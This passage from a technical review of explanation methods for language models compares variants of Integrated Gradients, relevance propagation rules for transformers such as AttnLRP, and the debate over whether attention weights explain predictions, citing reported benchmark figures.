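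Other paths between the baseline and the input also satisfy completeness. The original argument for the straight line was that only it always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same role and values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out IG within a class of methods.

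An early application of IG to text examined a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they require. IG gave high scores to sensible triggers, such as "how many" for a number. It also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which would be hard to guess from accuracy figures.

### The toy model again

The toy model f = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn has slopes 2 − 3n for "good" and −0.5 − 3g for "not". At "not good", where g and n are both 1, the slopes are −1 and −3.5. On the path from the empty text to "not good", g and n both equal α, so the slopes are 2 − 3α and −0.5 − 3α, which average 0.5 and −2.

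| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −1 | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| Leave-one-out | −1 | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |

Gradient times input matches leave-one-out because f is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. The slope for "good" stays at −1 as g falls from 1 to 0, so slope times distance equals the effect of deleting the word. IG matches the Shapley value because the term −3gn adds −3α to both slopes, which averages −1.5 along the path. Each word gets half of the interaction, as the Shapley axioms also require. For a product of three words, both methods would give each word a third.

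The methods no longer agree when the function is nonlinear in other ways. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zeros. The smaller input, x₁, determines the output along the whole straight path from the baseline, so IG assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, whereas the Shapley value assigns ½ to each. Gradient times input also gives 1 and 0, but leave-one-out gives 1 and 1 because setting either input to zero reduces the output by 1. Real classifiers have many such nonlinearities. The toy model also represents a word's presence as a single number, while a network receives hundreds of coordinates per word.

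### Points that are not words

The point halfway between the embedding of "good" and the baseline usually isn't the embedding of any word, whereas the points between a black picture and a photograph are darker versions of the photograph. The model never received these intermediate word vectors in training, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles real text. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends the zero vector as the baseline for text, while acknowledging that it is not a valid input either. The paper justifies this choice on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents complete unimportance.

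Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. Their method, Discretized IG, builds the path backwards from the word to the baseline:

1. Find the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor. The "greedy" version takes the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in the next step, and the "max-count" version takes the one with the most coordinates already between the word and the baseline.
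3. Adjust the anchor's remaining coordinates so that they also lie between the word and the baseline. The adjusted vector becomes a point on the path.
4. Repeat from the anchor until the path has enough points, then multiply the gradient at each point by the step to the next one and add up the results.

Sanyal and Ren tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) on three sets of film reviews. They report that their method beat IG and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on SST-2, a set of short review sentences, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 with IG to 0.310 with the greedy version of their method. The average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229, so the new points still did not coincide with words.

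The gain may not come from closeness to words. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between this distance and the result of another removal test averaged only 0.32. On full-length film reviews, choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary still achieved about 90% of the improvement over IG achieved by the best version of the method.

Discretized IG also makes completeness harder to reach in practice. Adding points to a straight line makes the sum more accurate, but adding anchors in Discretized IG increased the error, because each new anchor lengthens the path and changes its route. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between existing points. Three rounds of this reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9% but made the removal scores slightly worse.

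In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) observed that the anchors can lie far from the straight line or cluster together. Their version first places evenly spaced points on the line. It then searches for words near each point, chooses one by the greedy or max-count rule, and adjusts that word's coordinates as Discretized IG does. For DistilBERT on SST-2, they report a comprehensiveness of 0.389, against 0.301 for Discretized IG.

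With the same number of points, Uniform Discretized IG took six times as long as IG, and Discretized IG took twice as long. Uniform Discretized IG with 10 points took as long as IG with 60 and still did better on the removal test (0.285 against 0.242 for BERT on one set of reviews). But the sum of its scores missed the correct total by a median of about 15% to 31%, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 30% to 110% for Discretized IG. Errors this large remove much of the reason for choosing a method for its completeness.

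### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard traced the problem to a different cause. IG moves all the words away from the baseline together, so the intermediate points may represent a sentence with a different meaning from the original. Sequential IG moves one word at a time from the mask token's embedding to its own, keeping the other words fixed. For each word, it integrates the slopes along this path and sums the results over the coordinates. It then divides all the scores by a common factor.

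When every method used a mask baseline, Sequential IG outperformed IG on SST-2 for all three models. For BERT, comprehensiveness was 0.392 with Sequential IG and 0.345 with IG. However, IG did better for RoBERTa on full-length reviews (0.441 against 0.404).

By completeness, the coordinate scores that Sequential IG computes for a word sum to the output for the full text minus the output with only that word masked. This difference is the word's leave-one-out score, with a mask token in place of deletion. The final division doesn't change the ranking, so apart from numerical error, Sequential IG ranks words as leave-one-out does. For the toy model, Sequential IG gives −1 and −3.5 before the division, and it gives "great" and "superb" zero when both are present.

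If the aim is one score per word, computing the integral therefore takes much more work than leaving out each word in turn. A 25-word sentence needs 26 forward passes for leave-one-out, but 25 separate paths of perhaps 50 gradients each for Sequential IG. Enguehard needed about five days on one graphics processor to explain BERT's predictions for 2,000 full-length reviews. Using ten points per word reduced the computation and still gave better removal scores than IG with 250 points. Sequential IG's scores also don't add up to the output for the whole text. The average gap for BERT was 4.82, compared with 0.304 for IG.

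*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared integrated gradients (IG) with Sequential IG on a RoBERTa-based model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. Sequential IG took 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for IG, and did better only on comprehensiveness for texts of up to about ten tokens.

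### Zero, mask or padding?

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of path. Many experiments with IG on text use the padding token as the baseline. This token lengthens short texts so that all inputs have the same length. Enguehard argues that the model never learns a meaning for it, so its embedding could lie close to some words and far from others by accident. The mask token replaced all kinds of words during training. The table gives comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on SST-2 with both baselines.

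| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| Discretized IG | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential IG | 0.466 | 0.473 |

Changing the baseline helped IG far more than changing the path did, and with a mask baseline the straight path beat the discretized one. These results weaken the case that the main problem is points on the path that lie far from real words. They also cast doubt on the gain from Uniform Discretized IG. Sinha Roy and Kundu used a mask baseline for this method, their own, but the IG scores they report for SST-2 are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with a padding baseline. Their method scored 0.389, well above the 0.248 they list for IG but below the 0.445 Enguehard measured for IG with a mask baseline.

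Sinha Roy and Kundu give a separate reason to prefer the mask token. In their test, inputs containing only mask tokens produced outputs of 0.05 to 0.08 at lengths from 25 to 100 tokens, while padding produced 0.69 to 1.12. When the baseline output is near zero, the scores divide up nearly the whole output instead of its difference from an arbitrary value.

Aghababaei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the mask token. They compared zero vectors, mask tokens, padding tokens and the average of all embeddings on four text datasets. All four baselines had similar removal scores, but the mask token consistently did slightly worse. They chose the zero vector, mainly because it usually brought the baseline output closest to zero. Because the two studies disagree, it is sensible to test several baselines on the model in question. The mask baseline may also have looked better in Enguehard's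 test partly because that test, as described, masks the top words, so it represents a missing word the same way the baseline does.

No baseline solves the problem of interactions between words. In the agency study, IG gave most of the score for "are not lazy" to "not", so Aghababaei and colleagues added up the scores of words that belong together grammatically before displaying the results. Completeness makes such sums meaningful, as with the total of −1.5 for "not good" in the toy model. They also blanked out words whose scores had the opposite sign to the overall rating, which makes the display easier to read but hides the evidence against the prediction.

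### Jacobian Scopes: three targets for a language model

A language model that writes text outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the analyst has to decide which aspect of that distribution to explain. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, extend the gradient norm to three such aspects. (The similarly named Jacobian lens is a different method, for reading hidden states as words.)

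Let y be the last hidden state at the position where the model is about to predict a token. The unembedding matrix W turns y into logits, Wy. The Jacobian Jₜ is the table of slopes of every coordinate of y with respect to every coordinate of input token t's embedding. Computing the whole table would take one backward pass for each coordinate of y. Liu and colleagues instead choose one direction v and compute

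influenceₜ = ‖vᵀJₜ‖,

which needs a single backward pass for all input tokens. It measures how far y could move along v if the embedding of token t made a small move of fixed size.

| Scope | Direction v | What the influence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The target token's row in W | The logit of that token |
| Fisher | The direction in which a small move of y changes the distribution most | The distribution as a whole |
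| Temperature | The direction of y itself | How confident the prediction is |

Semantic Scope is the ordinary gradient norm for one logit. In an example with LLaMA-3.2, it attributed the prediction that a person was "liberal" mainly to "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

Fisher Scope is useful when many next tokens would be acceptable, as in translation. A plain gradient cannot explain a change in the whole distribution, because the usual measure of such a change, the KL divergence, is at its minimum when nothing has changed, and its gradient there is zero. Its curvature isn't zero and depends on the Fisher information matrix F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where p is the list of token probabilities. Fisher Scope takes v to be this matrix's leading eigenvector. Using the top 256 eigenvectors improved the results only slightly and required 256 times as many backward passes.

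Temperature Scope scores each input token by its influence on the length of the vector y, because lengthening y multiplies all the logits by the same factor and so concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks: predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. They replaced the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the log-probability of the correct token fell. The best Scope significantly beat the better of IG and gradient times input in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, IG won in one, and the remaining result was inconclusive.

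The margins were often small. For the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model on last words, the average falls were 1.32 for both Fisher and Temperature Scope, 1.30 for Semantic Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input, 1.19 for IG and 0.26 for random tokens. Choosing the best of the three Scopes in each combination also gives the Scopes more chances to come out ahead than the two rival methods have. More interestingly, Fisher and Temperature Scope did this well without using the correct token, which suggests that the tokens that can shift the whole distribution are mostly the ones on which the correct prediction depends.

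The method takes little compute. In one example the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, less than half the time of the forward pass. But the scores have no sign, and they depend on slopes at one point, so saturation can give an important token a low score. Some early tokens also receive high scores because of attention sinks, a tendency of language models to direct attention to the first tokens regardless of their content.

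### HETA: adding curvature and masking

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, respond to saturation by combining the gradient's own rate of change with a removal test. For an input token i and a predicted token T, the score is

Mᵢ × (βSᵢ + γIᵢ).

Mᵢ is a gate between 0 and 1 that estimates how much information flows from token i to the prediction through the attention layers. Sᵢ measures curvature using the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the log-probability of T. Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without token i masked. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 by default.

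Curvature doesn't solve the basic saturation problem. At x = 2, the first and second derivatives of min(x, 1) are both zero, so only the masking term can show that x mattered. The formula for estimating Sᵢ also uses only the curvature within a token's own embedding. In the toy model's logit, all the curvature comes from the interaction between "good" and "not", so this estimate would be zero for both words.

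Pramanik and colleagues also argue that IG itself can fail in a flat region. In their example, the function is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), the baseline is (−1, −1) and the input is (0, 0). IG gives both inputs zero, although a large enough x₁ would raise the output. But IG divides the change in output between the baseline and the input, and here the output is 0 at both points, so zero is the correct attribution for what IG measures.

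HETA scored far above its rivals on several of the study's tests. One of these tests takes the share of the attribution that falls on the relevant passage and subtracts the share that falls on an irrelevant one. The result cannot exceed 1 by this definition, but HETA's reported scores go up to 5.10, so they are hard to interpret. HETA's lead was small on a standard deletion test with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, where it scored 0.60, compared with 0.59 for the next best method and 0.52 for IG.

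The formula's three components, the gate, curvature and masking, all seemed to contribute in tests that left some of them out. The full method averaged 9.78 on a removal test, while the gate alone scored 3.12, curvature alone 2.89 and masking alone 2.23. Curvature and masking together scored 4.31.

HETA is slow for a gradient method because it masks every token separately and needs second derivatives (the Hessian). For GPT-J, explaining 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens took 455 seconds and 53 gigabytes of graphics memory. An approximation that simplifies the Hessian and processes the text in overlapping windows reduced this to 245 seconds and 32 gigabytes, and lowered the deletion score from 0.61 to 0.58. The windows can miss the influence of tokens far from the prediction, a particular drawback for long texts, where the savings matter most.

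## How does relevance propagation divide a prediction among words?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), developed for image classifiers in 2015, works backwards through the network one layer at a time, whereas gradient methods treat the network as a single function from the embeddings to the output. LRP starts with the class score, usually the logit, as the total relevance. It assigns each neuron in the last layer a share, divides that share among the neurons that feed into it, and repeats this down to the word embeddings. A word's score is the sum of the relevance assigned to its embedding's coordinates.

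Relevance propagation is based on conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer adds up to the class score. The word scores therefore sum to the class score, whereas Integrated Gradients scores sum to the difference between the class score for the input and the class score for a baseline.

### The basic rule

Suppose neuron j adds up its inputs xᵢ times their weights wᵢⱼ to get zⱼ. If the neuron holds relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule sends input i the amount

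Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

The fractions for one neuron sum to 1, so no relevance is lost. An input's relevance is the total it receives from all the neurons it feeds into.

If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the fractions become huge. The stabilised version, called the ε-rule, therefore adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

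Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ.

Consider a small network with inputs 1 and 2, two hidden ReLU neurons and output weights of 1 and 1.

| | From x₁ = 1 | From x₂ = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron with weights 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden neuron with weights 2 and −0.5 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| **Relevance of the input** | **3** | **1** | **4** |

The output is 3 + 1 = 4, so the hidden neurons receive relevance of 3 and 1. They pass their relevance on to the inputs in proportion to the contributions in the table, which gives 3 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

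Gradient times input gives the same answer here, since the slopes are 3 and 0.5. The two methods agree for any network of linear layers and ReLUs if ε is negligible and the biases (the constants that neurons add) keep their own share of the relevance. Several common rules make LRP differ:

- **Sharing the biases.** If the second hidden neuron had a bias of 1, the output would be 5. Dividing this bias equally between the inputs gives 3.5 and 1.5, while gradient times input still gives 3 and 1.
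- **Favouring positive contributions.** The γ-rule increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ when it calculates the shares, which reduces noise. In the original network, γ = 1 gives about 2.33 and 1.67.
- **Ignoring the slope of an activation function.** The identity rule passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, even where the function is flat.
- **Splitting products.** When two inputs multiply each other, each gets half of the relevance.

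The identity rule can help with saturation. For the "great" or "superb" classifier, min(g + s, 1), it passes the relevance of 1 through the flat part of the function, and each word gets 0.5. But a network could compute the same function as 1 − ReLU(1 − g − s). When both words are present, the ReLU outputs 0, so all the relevance stays with the constant 1 and both words score zero. LRP can therefore give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

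*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains that software can implement LRP as gradient times input with modified slopes at certain layers, so that it needs only one backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP's rules to the graph of operations that automatic differentiation software already records, aiming to make LRP work on any architecture.

### The first experiments on text

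*Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to apply LRP to text. Its convolutional network sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with 80.19% accuracy. The network represented each word with a ready-made, static word2vec embedding of 300 numbers. Each of its 800 filters scanned the text two words at a time, and the network kept only each filter's highest value. LRP gave all of a filter's relevance to the word pair that produced that value.

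To test the scores, the researchers took posts that the network had classified correctly and replaced words with zero vectors, starting with the most relevant. Accuracy fell faster when they ranked words by LRP than when they used the squared gradient norm or a random order. In misclassified posts, removing the words with the lowest LRP scores for the true topic raised accuracy, which suggests that negative scores identify evidence against a topic.

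The squared gradient norm is a weak baseline because it has no sign, so it can't distinguish words that support the prediction from words that count against it. This network consists of linear layers, ReLUs and maximum operations, so its LRP scores should be close to gradient times input, but the researchers didn't test this. The experiment supports using signed contributions over sensitivity, but it doesn't show that LRP's layer-by-layer rules add anything.

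In a longer study, Arras and colleagues compared the network with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that reached 80.10%. For this model, LRP scores a word as its weight times its input value, plus an equal share of the bias. Some of the SVM's highest-scoring words looked odd. "Henry" scored highly for the space topic because 79.1% of its occurrences in the training data were in that topic. The network's top words were more clearly related to their topics, and some of them never appeared in the training posts, because word2vec places them near words that did.

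The researchers concluded that the network was more explainable. However, the odd scores describe the linear model accurately, so the researchers were judging plausibility rather than faithfulness.

They also used the scores to build a vector for each document. The simpler version multiplies each word's embedding by the word's relevance and adds up the results. The finer version multiplies each coordinate by its own relevance, which can keep the part of an ambiguous word's embedding that matters for the topic. They then predicted the topic of each document in one half of the test set from the nearest document vectors in the other half.

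| How the word embeddings are weighted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equally | 62.1% |
| By how rare each word is | 68.2% |
| By LRP score per word | 78.5% |
| By LRP score per coordinate | 80.8% |

Unlike the first two, the relevance-weighted vectors have the advantage of containing information from a classifier that was about 80% accurate, because LRP explained the topic that the trained network had predicted. They are useful summaries, but their accuracy is only indirect evidence that the word scores are right.

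### What transformers break

Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and today's language models, contain operations that the basic rule doesn't cover. In an attention layer, each position has a query, a key and a value vector. The layer compares one position's query with the other positions' keys, and softmax turns the results into attention weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors. Other layers normalise each vector by dividing it by a measure of its size.

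According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward blocks. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the value vectors. This is stable, but it ignores how words influence the attention weights.

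Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, proposed or justified a rule for each difficult operation.

Softmax outputs positive numbers even when all its inputs are zero. If a rule gives relevance to a zero input, the next step down divides by that zero. In one example, two earlier ways of forcing softmax to conserve relevance produced scores as large as 10¹⁵, compared with at most 4 for AttnLRP. AttnLRP gives input i

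Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′),

where sᵢ is the softmax output and R′ is the relevance arriving from above. A zero input gets nothing, and a hidden bias term absorbs the remaining relevance. Conservation therefore holds only if this bias counts as part of the total.

Attention also multiplies weights by values, and queries by keys. Applying the ε-rule to both factors would count the product twice, so AttnLRP gives each factor half of the product's relevance. In the "not good" model, this rule splits the interaction of −3 equally between the two words, so "good" gets 0.5 and "not" gets −2, which are the Shapley values.

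Normalisation creates a different problem because doubling a vector hardly changes its normalised version. Gradient times input is therefore close to zero, and almost all the relevance is assigned to a bias term. AttnLRP follows CP-LRP in treating the divisor as a constant and passing the relevance through unchanged.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the rules by removing tokens from most to least relevant, and then in the opposite order. The table gives the area between the two resulting curves for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. A larger area is better.

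| Method | Film reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |

The gap between AttnLRP and gradient times input shows that the modified rules matter in a deep transformer, unlike in the small convolutional network. Integrated Gradients may have been at a disadvantage because it used only 20 points on its path. A method that combines attention weights with gradients scored 9.79 on Wikipedia, much closer to AttnLRP's score.

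### The order of multiplication

The rule for products can give different scores when the same numbers are multiplied in a different order. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this flaw with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule splits the 24 equally between the 4 and the pair, so the three numbers score 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they score 12, 6 and 6. Their Shapley values would each be 8. In two simplified attention networks that computed the same function in different orders, the AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

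Standard attention has a softmax between its two matrix products, so software can't simply reorder them. You et al. argue that softmax is also a source of error. On short review sentences, BERT's leave-one-out scores correlated at 0.52 with CP-LRP, which skips softmax, and at 0.22 with AttnLRP. On full-length reviews, the two correlations were almost the same (0.26 and 0.25).

These correlations don't show which method is more faithful, because leave-one-out itself handles redundant words poorly. When You and colleagues removed words in both orders, as in the AttnLRP test, leave-one-out scored 3.14 on full-length reviews, far below AttnLRP (6.36) and CP-LRP (6.75). On the short sentences, AttnLRP scored slightly higher than CP-LRP (0.83 versus 0.79). Whether it helps to send relevance through softmax therefore seems to depend on the model and the text.

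### Does position deserve a share?

A transformer needs information about word order, which positional encodings provide. Some models add a vector for each position to the token's embedding. Many newer ones use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods lose the relevance that belongs to these encodings. They support this with three lemmas:

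1. If the model adds position vectors to the embeddings, reporting only the embeddings' relevance breaks conservation.
2. With the new rules, relevance is conserved in models that use positions inside attention. (The proof assumes that all the other rules conserve it.)
3. Existing rules can give every token a score of zero when the output depends only on position.

The proof of the third lemma uses a two-token model whose query, key and value weights are all zero. Its output comes from a constant and a term for the distance between the tokens, so earlier rules assign both tokens zero relevance. Bakish and colleagues call the resulting blank heatmap unfaithful, but zero is the correct score for the words themselves, because replacing either one would leave the output unchanged. The heatmap does omit the effect of their positions.

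PA-LRP gives each token a score for its content plus a score for its position. When a model adds position vectors to token embeddings, PA-LRP divides the relevance between the two in proportion to their contributions to the sum. For rotary encodings, the position in each layer receives half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. The final scores keep only positive relevance, so they no longer add up to the output even if the rules conserve relevance.

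On film reviews with LLaMA 2, one removal score rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796, and a measure of error in the output fell by 14.5%. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3, the removal score rose from 0.365 to 0.377. For the much smaller TinyLLaMA, the paper reports a 51% reduction in error with a version that uses only the positional scores. The full method reduced the error by 39% and did slightly worse than AttnLRP on a related test.

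The positional scores alone did almost as well as AttnLRP on LLaMA 2 (0.771). Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries much of the signal. However, for rotary encodings these scores come from the relevance of each token's query and key, which also depend on the word. A high positional score can therefore reflect the word's content, so anyone who wants to know which words mattered should look at the positional scores separately from the rest.

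### Sending the target backwards

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) passes a vector backwards instead of amounts of relevance. It starts with the target token's vector in the unembedding matrix, whose dot product with the last hidden state gives the logit. It then computes, layer by layer, the vector that would play the same role in each earlier layer. A word's score is the dot product of its embedding and the target vector that reaches its position. The same backward pass can also score attention heads and individual neurons.

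LTP separates the paths that carry content, such as the value vectors, from those that control its flow, such as the queries and keys. By default, values get a weight of one half, and queries and keys get a quarter each. AttnLRP's repeated halving produces the same weights, and LTP also uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, so the two methods should give very similar word scores. LTP's main new feature is that the user can change how much weight goes to content and how much to control. In a test on factual sentences, word scores worked best with 50% to 70% of the weight on content.

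Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They measured how much probability the correct next token kept when the model saw only the top-scoring words, and subtracted the amount it kept when those words were removed. LTP scored 28.1 on factual sentences, 74.8 on questions about a passage and 30.2 on film reviews. The best competing method on each task, always a simple attention score, reached 19.6, 72.4 and 11.9. LTP's large lead on reviews suggests that it is better at collecting evidence spread over many words. But the main comparison doesn't include AttnLRP or any other version of LRP, so the results don't show that LTP improves on the method it most resembles.

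The single backward pass saves a lot of time on long texts. The question-answering task took 129 seconds, compared with about 90 minutes for two methods that process each component separately. As in AttnLRP, the softmax step absorbs some of the total, about 2.3% per layer. The sum of the word scores is far from the logit, with a normalised error of 0.73 compared with 1.01 for gradient times input, so the scores can rank the words but don't divide the prediction into exact shares.

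## Do attention weights show which words mattered?

Transformers already compute attention weights for tokens to make a prediction, so many researchers have used these weights as word scores. In BERT, the relevant weights are those of the special token that feeds the classifier head. They are never negative, so they are easy to display as a heatmap.

An attention layer outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight.

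| Token | Attention weight | Worth of its value vector to the class score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| **Class score** | | | **0.59** |

The first token gets nine times as much attention as the second, but the second contributes more than five times as much to the score. If the second token's value were −5, it would lower the score for the class, but its attention weight would still be 0.1.

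Even the contributions in the table hold only while the weights stay fixed. The weights must sum to 1, so deleting the first token, which gets the most attention, would give the second a weight of 1 and raise the score from 0.59 to 5.

### The dispute of 2019

The best-known experiments on this question used an older kind of classifier, the bidirectional LSTM. This recurrent network reads the text word by word in both directions and computes a hidden state at each position. A single attention layer then averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

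In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. On short review sentences, attention had an average τ of about 0.39 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both averages were only about 0.1. With an encoder that processes each word separately instead of the LSTM, the average τ with gradients rose to 0.69 on the sentences and about 0.65 on the posts. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the LSTM, whose hidden state at one word also contains information about other words.

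Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that many irrelevant words can add noise to a rank correlation. But the same noise should affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was generally much better than the agreement of either with attention weights.

For their other test, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but the search found weights concentrated on "was" that gave practically the same output. Similar alternatives existed for many texts. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words are strong evidence and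 changing the weights often changed positive predictions.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim: that attention weights correctly rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those states represent. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and continued down the ranking until the predicted class changed. If the ranking is good, the class should change after few removals.

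Removing hidden states in order of attention weight usually changed a model's decision after fewer removals than removing them in random order. But it often took more removals than ranking the same hidden states by the gradient of the decision with respect to their attention weights. For each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. With both rankings, the decision often changed only after a large share of the hidden states had been removed, which makes for a poor explanation when a text has several hundred words. In models without an encoder, decisions changed much sooner, and attention generally did as well as gradients or better.

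### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the new weights. An average full-length film review has 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so many different sets of weights unsurprisingly give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the assumption that an explanation must be the only possible one.

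They proposed four tests:

1. **Equal weights.** Train the classifier with the same weight on every position. If it does just as well, the task is a poor test of attention.
2. **Random seeds.** Train the classifier eight times from different starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
3. **Guidance.** Give the trained weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and see whether they help it classify.
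4. **A trained adversary.** Train a second LSTM to match the first one's predictions while using different attention weights on all the texts.

In the seed test, weights were stable on short review sentences but varied a lot for patients without diabetes. Finding alternative weights for those patients is therefore less impressive. The table gives the results of the other tests as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

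| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
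| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Attention made little difference on the review sentences, and even less on two news datasets, which Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped. On the four remaining datasets, the simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. Adversarially trained models with very different weights could match the LSTM's predictions, but on three datasets those weights worked poorly in the simple network.

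The guidance test shows that trained attention picks out words useful for the task, but not that the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words, which faithfulness requires. The adversary is also weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because it is a different model, and each set of weights could be accurate for the model that produced it.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for a prediction, so they treated the existence of other attention weights that gave the same prediction as a refutation. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can still serve as a plausible explanation, although they agree that such alternatives should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. Serrano and Smith show that attention is a noisy ranking of importance even for the vectors it directly multiplies,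 a result that holds whether or not explanations must be unique.

### Why transformers are different

Each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, and every head computes its own weights. Each pair of positions therefore has 144 weights in each direction, and the analyst has to decide how to combine them.

In later layers, attention weights apply to hidden states that already mix information from several words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated how much of each hidden state comes from the token at its own position. After the first layer, the median was only 30.6%, so a high weight on the position of "good" in a later layer may mostly reflect other words. Information can also bypass attention through residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and the feed-forward blocks change the result again.

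Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that equal attention weights make a translation model much worse, whereas even random weights have little effect on some LSTM text classifiers. Weights may therefore be harder to swap without changing the output in models that rely on attention more heavily than those classifiers do.

### Rollout: following attention back to the input

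Attention rollout traces the weights through all the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights over the heads in each layer to get a matrix W, and represent the residual connection by mixing W equally with the identity matrix I:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

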